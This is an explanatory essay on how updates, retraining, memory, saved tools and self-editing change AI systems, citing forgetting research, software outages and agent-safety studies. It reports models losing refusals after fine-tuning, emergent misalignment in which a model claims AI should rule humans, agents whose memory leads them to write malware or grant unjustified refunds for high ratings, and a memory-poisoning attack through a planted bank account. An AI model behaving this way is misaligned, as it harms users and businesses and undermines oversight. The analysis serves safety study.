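A network with two weights illustrates the mechanism. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 0.5. Its developers now train it to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect on this task because its input is 0, so training changes only the first weight, from 0.5 to 0. The network has learned the new task, but its output on the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

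Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks. Training didn't find them because the new examples contain no information about the old task. Large networks have many more weights, but they also use the same weights for many abilities, so training one ability can overwrite another.

The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the example, it gives weights of 0 and 1. But developers must store old data and train on it again, and European data protection law restricts how long they may keep personal data. Old examples may also be wrong now. A spam filter that replays mail from before the Nigerian bank letters keeps relearning that "nigeria" is harmless.

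Developers can instead penalize changes to the weights. Suppose training minimizes the squared error on the new task plus the squared distance of the weights from their old values. The first weight then settles at 0.25, so the network outputs 0.25 on the new task instead of 0, and 0.75 on the old one instead of 1. It forgets less than it would without the penalty, but it also learns the new task less well. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) introduced a better-known version, which puts the largest penalties on changes to the weights that mattered most to the old task. This helps when different tasks rely on different weights. In this example both weights matter equally to the old task, so weighting the penalty this way would make no difference.

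A third option is to freeze the old weights and add a separate module for each new task. This avoids overwriting anything, but the network grows with every task, the program has to select the right module for each input, and improving one module doesn't improve the others.

Full retraining on old and new data together avoids much of this. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, it can also remove biases that have built up over many small updates. But it takes the most computing power and does not prevent negative flips.

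### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has been trained for a very long time can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, meaning it gets worse at learning new things. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If training pushes the sum below 0 for every input, the unit always outputs 0. Slightly changing its weights then has no effect, so its gradient is also 0 and gradient descent stops adjusting it. As more units end up like this, less of the network can still learn.

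Growing weights can have a similar effect. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 100 by only 0.01%.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on long sequences of tasks. Ordinary networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a simple linear model would. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small share of the units that contributed least. But resetting a unit discards what it had learned, and a unit that contributes little to current tasks may have been important for a rare old one. It is unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for LLMs, since developers can start again from an earlier checkpoint or train a new model.

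### Safety behaviour

Late in an LLM's training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern as the CodeBot example, that a model which keeps learning could accidentally lose its safety training. The paper presents no measurements of this, but earlier fine-tuning experiments support the concern.

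In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. Afterwards, the models complied with harmful requests more often. One possible explanation is forgetting. Another is that training on thousands of examples in which the model does as it is told, with hardly any refusals, teaches it to comply in general. Training on openly harmful examples increased compliance with harmful requests even more.

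In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as how to write the code.

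Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and in much smaller open models. The effect is worrying for coding assistants that learn from their users, because a programmer may accept insecure code without noticing. But the original experiment used only insecure code as training data, while a real assistant would learn from mostly harmless examples. We therefore can't estimate from the experiment how likely the effect is in ordinary retraining.

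Some defences look promising. Researchers at OpenAI found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. Another method, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model is then less likely to adopt the behaviour in general, and it mostly behaves normally when developers leave the instruction out after training. But developers need to know what is wrong with the data to write the instruction.

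Developers can also replay safety examples during further training. This should help if the model would otherwise forget its refusals by accident. It helped little in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, because users' ratings rewarded harmful answers and replay did not remove that incentive.

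## Why upgrades also endanger rule-based systems

Upgrades can endanger even programs that consist only of hand-written rules. Such programs cannot lose their refusals or learn to flatter their users, because their rules change only when someone edits them, and programmers can read every line first. But two of the best-known software failures of the past fifteen years began with routine upgrades to such programs.

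### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading system and sent smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges to fill them. On 1 August 2012 SMARS malfunctioned, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and published a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

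The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. An order could switch on Power Peg with a flag, a yes-or-no marker. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved this counter to an earlier point in the program. This left Power Peg with no working way to stop, but nobody noticed because Knight did not retest the unused feature.

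In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the programme, meant to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's old flag to switch the new code on. From 27 July its staff installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation.

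On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag still switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

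One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Going back to the old code didn't bring back the old behaviour, because that code had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag.

Installing the code in stages didn't help either, presumably because orders for the new programme only began to arrive on 1 August. Until then, a server without the new code would have looked just like the others.

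The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check or a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have prevented the disaster. It also criticized Knight's response to an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data in real trading. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

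### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. In July 2024, an update to patterns of suspicious behaviour that the company's engineers write by hand caused Falcon to fail. Falcon also contains learned models, but they played no part in the failure.

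CrowdStrike treated these patterns differently from code, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains:

| | Code and learned models | Behaviour patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Automated and manual tests of every release | A stress test for each new type of pattern, then a validation program for each pattern |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own staff first, then early adopters, then everyone | No gradual release |
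| Customers' choice | Could stay one or two versions behind | Little or none |

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no failures at first, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon did not need to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases also used wildcards there. The stress test in March found no problem, and four patterns released in March and April worked as intended.

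At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a specific requirement for the 21st input. The validation program approved that pattern because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon then tried to read the 21st item of a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that by then the update had affected 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The number of Windows machines running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its previous level until 29 July.

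CrowdStrike had a sensible reason for treating patterns differently. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a pattern that spends weeks in testing may arrive too late. Although the patterns were only data and contained no instructions for the computer to execute, data can determine which instructions a program executes. The new requirement made Falcon run part of its code in a way that had never been tested.

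CrowdStrike says it released the patterns because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validation program and the success of the four earlier patterns. Those successes were weaker evidence than they seemed, because all four patterns had a wildcard in the 21st place and releasing them amounted to running the same test four times.

### Dependencies nobody has recorded

At both companies, a change to one part of a system could break an assumption that other parts relied on. Knight's eight servers all had to interpret the flag the same way, and Power Peg relied on the counter being in a particular place. CrowdStrike's definition, validation program and code all had to use the same number of inputs. Nobody had written these dependencies down in a form that a person or a program would check before each change.

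Developers can rarely test every combination of settings. A program with 30 on-off settings has 435 pairs of settings, which a company could perhaps test, but all 30 can be combined in more than a billion ways. Developers therefore test the combinations they expect to matter, and can miss problems caused by a dependency that nobody recorded.

Learned components add dependencies through data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, summarizes Google's experience with this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When developers add, remove or alter one input and retrain a model, the weights on all the other inputs may change. Ordinary programming tools can list which pieces of code use which others, but similar tools for data are much less common.

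The principle means that improving one part can damage the whole. Suppose three spam filters vote on ten messages. The first is wrong on messages 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4, 5 and 6, and the third on 7, 8, 9 and 10. No two filters are wrong about the same message, so the majority is right every time. The developers then improve the third filter so that it is wrong only on messages 1 and 4. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority is now wrong on both messages, so the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

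Correcting an error can also cause harm if another program has adapted to it. Suppose a spam filter's scores are half as high as they should be, so a score of 0.3 means a 60% chance of spam. A second program quarantines attachments if the message scores above 0.45, which corresponds to a 90% chance. When the filter's developers correct its scores, a message with a 60% chance of being spam scores 0.6, and the second program quarantines its attachments, even though 40% of such messages are legitimate.

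The filter's developers may not know that the second program exists. Sculley and colleagues call such a program an *undeclared consumer*. They recommend access restrictions, which make it harder to use a model's output without telling the developers. The second program can also use a frozen copy of the filter until someone has checked the new version, although the copy may become outdated.

Taken literally, "Changing Anything Changes Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes have no noticeable effect. But developers often can't tell beforehand which changes those are.

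### Language-model products

A chatbot or coding assistant has both kinds of dependency. It contains ordinary code, with flags and settings like Knight's, and a neural network. Nobody can work out from the network's weights how it will react to a new sentence in its instructions. Several failures in 2025 and 2026 came from changes to other parts of the system, while the weights stayed the same.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, had three such incidents within six months. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes them. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change in the belief that it would help. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users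 asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, and its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, admitted that someone had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began to publish Grok's prompts.

The third incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), describes a failure similar to Knight's. An update to another part of the code had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI's staff found three lines that were responsible by removing lines and testing the result. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another told it to be engaging, and the third told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which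 meant answering hateful posts in kind.

This explanation may be incomplete. A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's published prompt to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that xAI had also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users were already complaining of a rightward tilt. The new prompt and the old instructions pushed Grok in a similar direction, so each may have contributed. Separating their effects would require testing Grok with both, with each alone and with neither, and xAI has published no such comparison.

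If xAI is right about the cause, publishing the prompt offered little protection, because the harmful lines apparently came from elsewhere in the code.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change in how the servers shared their work raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

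The third bug was in the code that picks the next token (a word or part of a word). An LLM gives each possible token a probability, and the program then chooses at random among the more likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that on one type of chip the program sometimes dropped the most likely token, so they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. But it had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results.

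Knight got into trouble by leaving old code in place. Deleting unused code is usually good advice, but Anthropic got into trouble by removing the December workaround, which was still in use and did more than the people who wrote it knew.

The bugs took weeks to find. Anthropic's evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

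Something similar happened again in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it at every later turn too, so Claude seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
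| An instruction to keep answers short | Less wordiness | Coding got worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 to 20 April |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. The second introduced a bug that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. The third change showed no regression in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

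These cases come mostly from the companies' own explanations, and companies don't publish one for every fault. They show that such failures happen, but we can't use them to calculate how often.

### Is frequent change riskier?

One response to all this is to change systems less often. Suppose each release has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such fault in $n$ releases is

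$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

If each release independently has a 0.5% risk of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault in a year is about 2% with four releases and about 84% with daily releases. With a release every five hours, the pace that Cursor advertises for Composer, the chance is more than 99.9%. For daily releases to be as safe as quarterly ones, each would need a fault risk of about 0.0055%, which is 91 times lower.

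Many software engineers would object that a quarterly release contains three months of changes, so it should not have the same risk as a daily one. Suppose instead that each day's work has a 0.5% chance of containing a serious fault. A quarterly release then has about a 37% chance of containing at least one. Over the whole year the chance is 84%, and release frequency changes neither that chance nor the number of faults.

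The argument for small changes is that they fail less often and are easier to reverse. If a fault appears after a daily release, the engineers have one day's work to search and can often undo the release without losing much else. After a quarterly release, they have 91 days' work to search, and undoing the release also removes every improvement in it.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its traditional measures include how often a team releases, how long it takes to restore service after a failure, and its *change failure rate*, the share of releases that cause a problem. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, the report shows that the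 best teams still make small, frequent changes under tight version control.

This is decent evidence that teams can release often and still get good results, but weaker evidence that frequent releases cause those results. A team with skilled engineers and thorough automatic tests can release often safely, and would probably have few failures on any schedule. RedMonk (2025), another analyst firm, also reports that the change failure rate never fitted well statistically with DORA's other measures, so the link between speed and safety may be weaker than the slogans suggest.

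The failure rate per release can also be misleading. A team that releases daily and has 1% of its releases fail will average between three and four failures a year. A team that releases quarterly and has 10% fail will average one every two and a half years. The first team has the lower failure rate, but its users see more failures. Which team's users are better off depends on how bad each failure is and how long it lasts.

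The argument for small changes works well for an ordinary website, where a fault shows up within minutes and an engineer can restore the old version before the fault does much harm. It works less well if the harm comes quickly or outlasts the fault. Knight lost its money in under an hour. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but many of its customers' computers stayed down for days. Knight also made the problem worse by removing the new code, so a company has to test its way of restoring the old version before relying on it.

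A change's effects also have to be small, and the size of the edit doesn't reliably predict them. CrowdStrike's failure took only one new criterion, and Anthropic's loss of coding quality came from a two-sentence instruction. The only way to learn how much a sentence changes an LLM's behavior is to run the model with and without it.

Random variation limits such tests, as it limits error triggers for retraining. If a new prompt lowers a coding assistant's success rate from 80% to 77%, two independent runs of about 1,400 problems each are needed for the drop to equal two standard errors. If ten smaller changes each lower the rate by 0.3 points instead, detecting any one of them takes about 140,000 problems in each run. As with CodeBot's updates, the losses can add up unnoticed unless the team also compares each new version with a much older one.

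## Agents that change through memory, tools and their own edits

At Knight, CrowdStrike and xAI, a person wrote each change, even if nobody foresaw its effect. An AI agent can also change as a by-product of its work. It may save notes about earlier tasks, write small programs to reuse or, in a few recent experiments, alter its own weights. Nobody reviews these changes before they take effect unless the developers have built in a review step.

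### Can a system with fixed weights learn?

The model inside such an agent may stay exactly as its developers released it. But its answer depends on its input as well as its weights, and the input can include notes from earlier work. Leaving randomness aside, the answer to a request $x$ is

$$y = f(w, m_t, x)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $m_t$ for the notes at time $t$. Even if $w$ never changes, the same request can get one answer in March and another in June because the notes have changed. The model has not learned anything, but the agent has, in the ordinary sense that experience has changed what it does.

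Memory makes an agent harder to test. A network that reads ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible inputs. If it also reads a memory of twenty on-off notes, it has about 1.07 billion, and a tester who leaves the memory empty can try only 1,024 of them.

How easily people can deal with a bad change depends on where the agent keeps it:

| | Can people inspect it? | Can they undo it? | Can they trace its cause? |
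|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Yes, it is text | Yes, by ending the session | Usually, from the transcript |
| Memory kept between sessions | Yes, if someone reads it | They can delete a note, but not what it has already caused | Only if the note records its source |
| Saved tools and skills | Yes, but faults in code can be hard to see | They can remove a tool, though other programs may need it | Often, from the version history |
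| Weights | Mostly through tests | They can restore an older version, but not remove one lesson | Rarely, since many examples affect the same weights |

On these criteria, memory looks much safer than changes to the weights, but a note that anyone can read may still change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, a decline they call *misevolution*. They studied the effects of changes to each of four parts of an agent, which are its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps in which it calls the model and combines the results).

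To study changes to the model itself, the researchers examined systems that invent their own practice tasks and train on them. These systems generally did worse on safety tests after training, even when their training data contained nothing openly harmful. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. When the researchers ran such training themselves for 200 steps, testing the models every 10, safety declined gradually.

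In their first memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a set of real programming problems three times and saved the strategies that had helped. The model's weights did not change. The researchers then asked the agent for harmful software, with and without these strategies in its context.

| | Refused | Produced what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
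| Without memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory and a reminder to decide independently | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the remaining cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. Notes on how to solve programming problems may lead the model to treat a request for malware as one more problem to solve. A long context might itself weaken refusals, so it would help to repeat the test with an equally long text on an unrelated subject.

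In a second experiment they wrote 40 case histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the feedback on them, then ended with a new request. Seven LLMs answered these requests, and an LLM and a person judged whether the answers harmed the user or the business. No answer was unsafe without the histories, but on average 71.8% were unsafe with them, and the reminder reduced this only to 51.4%. In one case the history favoured calming people down, and the agent advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

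Because the researchers wrote these histories to make a bad shortcut tempting, the experiment shows that a history can mislead capable models, but not how often this would happen in real use.

### How a good rating teaches a bad habit

To see whether such a history could arise by itself, Shao and colleagues had a customer service agent deal with simulated users for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating.

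An example with invented ratings shows how one refund could have this effect:

1. The agent refunds customers whose goods are faulty, and they give it five stars. It explains the rules to customers with no valid claim, and they give it two or three. It saves each request with its action and rating.
2. A customer who sat on his headphones demands a refund. The agent gives in and gets five stars.
3. Another customer with no valid claim writes in. The agent searches its memory for similar cases and finds the headphones (refund, five stars) and two explanations (two and three stars).
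4. It copies the action with the best rating, gets five stars again and saves this case too.
5. The next search finds two refunds and one explanation, so the case for a refund looks stronger still.

Every rating is honest and nobody has attacked the agent, but the ratings don't measure the company's loss. An unjustified refund pleases a customer as much as a justified one, so further experience strengthens the agent's habit of granting refunds.

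The example also suggests why the collapse was sudden. In online learning with a step size of 0.1, one observation moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward the observed value, whereas a note can have its full effect the first time the agent finds it and on every similar request after that. But the evidence for a sudden change is weak, because it comes from one simulated job with ten requests per test. Even if a test finds no unsafe answers, the true rate could be as high as 26% (at that rate, ten safe answers in a row occur about 5% of the time), so an earlier, slower decline could have gone unnoticed.

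### Tools and workflows

An agent can also write a program for one task and keep it for later ones. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task of each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. In the second, the archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder to a system file, which a program that doesn't check paths could overwrite.

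Across eight LLMs, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. LLMs also write insecure code when they write a new program each time, so these figures don't show that saving tools is riskier. But a flaw in a saved tool recurs every time the agent uses it.

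An agent can also reuse a tool on a task the tool doesn't suit. One agent wrote a program that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, and later used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. Testing the program when it was first written would probably have missed this, so the researchers recommend checking a tool again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting. They did not test this remedy.

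Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the 371 resulting samples into tools. The best of six LLMs refused 7.3% of the samples, and two refused one sample each. Telling agents to assess safety before making a tool raised the refusal rate to about 69% for the two LLMs with reported results. To judge how useful that instruction is, a developer would also need to know how many harmless projects it makes an agent reject.

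The cause was least obvious in the workflow experiment, where a program spent 20 rounds adjusting an agent's workflow to improve its coding. In the simple design it ended with, the model makes three attempts and a further step combines them or chooses the best. With this design, the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to favor detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If the three attempts were independent and a refusal survived only when all three refused, the expected rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. The design has no explicit reference to safety, so someone reading it could easily approve it.

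A later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), supports some of these findings with newer models. It tested 13, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a range of dangers and found that reward hacking through memory and the unsafe reuse of tools persisted at levels too high to ignore. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection, which agrees with their partial success in the earlier experiments. But the two papers come from the same laboratory in Shanghai and share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication. The report also found that agents did not seem to become less safe after taking in posts from Moltbook, an online community for AI agents.

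### What deletion can't undo

An attacker can exploit memory too. Suppose an agent handles a company's email and saves useful facts. A stranger writes that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the agent saves the new account number. Weeks later, it finds the number in its notes when paying an invoice. Unless the note records its source, the agent can't tell that the number came from a stranger. This attack, called *memory poisoning*, requires no access to the model or its training data.

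Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, argues more generally that if an agent's state persists between tasks, corrupted state and unintended behaviour can persist too. He wants trusted records of where information came from, and limits on the agent's authority that the agent can't change. His experiment uses a simulated bacterium with a very small controller, so it offers little evidence about LLM agents.

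Once the company notices the fraud, it can delete the false note, but this doesn't recover the money. The agent may also have copied the account number into a supplier list, a payment program and a weekly summary. If the company trains new versions on records of the agent's work, as Cursor does with Composer, training may already have built a bad habit into the weights.

The refund agent has a similar problem. Suppose it refunds the headphones in round 55, then makes one unjustified refund every five rounds, and each gets a five-star rating. By round 100 it has saved nine more notes. If an operator deletes the headphones note, the agent can still learn from the other nine that unjustified refunds get five-star ratings.

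The operator could restore a copy of the memory from before round 55, but would lose everything useful that the agent has saved since. Or the agent could record which notes it had read when it wrote each new one, so that a program could delete a bad note together with everything based on it. These records quickly become unwieldy, because if each note draws on five earlier ones, a single note can depend on up to 155 others within three steps.

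Memory is therefore easier to correct than weights if someone finds the fault early, but deleting a bad note fixes less the longer the agent has acted on it.

### SEAL

Some researchers want models to put new knowledge into their weights themselves. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material, or *self-edit*. To learn a passage of text, it goes through these steps:

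1. The model reads the passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
2. A program trains a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more statements like those that produced the best copy.

Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, while training on the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better statements, the model reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The way a text is rewritten for training can evidently matter more than whether the model trains on it at all.

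SEAL also chose training settings for a smaller model on visual puzzles and solved them in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had learned to choose the settings. The test included only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the higher rate represents 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training.

When SEAL learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It also needs questions with known answers, which a deployed agent seldom has. Testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take about two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

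The model chooses only the data and some settings in this process, and a fixed training program does the rest. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model, but that so many possibilities would be hard to test.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026 Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model edit its own weights without a training program. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, access to its weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a workspace for running code. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test edits. The software blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change itself.

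The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish. About a third of its answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. In an early session it compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction $u$ in which the two differed. It then changed two weight matrices in one layer by the rule

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

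which shrinks the part of the layer's output along $u$ by 5%. If $u$ points along the first of two coordinates, an output of (10, 4) becomes (9.5, 4). The edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it on problems reserved for this purpose, and the model decided whether to go ahead. The first eight sessions ended like this:

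| Session | Result | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Submitted | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | No edit survived the model's own tests | – | – |
| 5, 6 | Withdrawn after the check | 0.2 points each | – |
| 8 | Submitted | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

Two sessions under an earlier version of this procedure also produced no edit.

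Each of these sessions starts from the original weights, and each new edit replaces the previous one, so the gains don't build on one another. Fan and colleagues' claim that the model "only gets better" over the sessions is therefore misleading. The results of the three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order, as three different results in random order would one time in six.

The check on reserved problems was also a poor guide, giving the best edit and the nearly useless one the same score. One reason may be that it limited answers to 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the final test.

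The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers. It reduced the share of unfinished answers by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, so better completion could account for the whole gain in accuracy. Finishing more answers is useful, but it is far from a general increase in ability. A higher token limit or a program that stops repetition might have some of the same effect without changing any weights.

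Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, the one with 4 billion made harmful edits and withdrew them, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In a separate task, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise, until the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model then repaired the copy, which the researchers call self-repair even though the model was not repairing itself. It found the damaged matrix and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with its own 58.5%. Accuracy would have reached 55.0% if the model had made only its change to that matrix, but it also changed 19 undamaged ones.

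They argue that people can read such edits and reverse them like changes to ordinary code, which is partly true. A change of 0.5 to one setting is far easier to read than the result of a training run, and anyone with the original weights can restore them. But reading the edit doesn't reveal its effects on other behaviour, and the tests covered accuracy and unfinished answers, not whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Withdrawing an edit can also fail. In one early session, the model's last message contained code to remove its edit, but the software didn't run code in last messages, so the edit stayed on disk.

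The Rio Times found no independent replication, but the preprint had been public for only ten days when it looked. The closest precedent is an experiment described in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology blog post two weeks before the preprint, in which GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model. According to The Rio Times, the edits stopped the small model from repeating itself endlessly, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, but Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably succeeded only because its training data included similar experiments by people.

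### Context or weights?

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes, and then argues against, the view that agents with good enough memory may not need to change their weights at all. On this view, models learn inefficiently during training, but developers only have to train a model once to use it in billions of sessions. Users need a model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this and can take more text into account.

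The essay replies that some skills, such as winning elections or building a company, are hard to practise in a simulator, so a model has to learn them from scarce real-world experience. It estimates that laboratories use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and says this work teaches the models almost nothing. It also expresses doubt that good learning over short sessions will carry over to long ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a model's performance may suffer if its developers train it on short contexts and then serve it with long ones.

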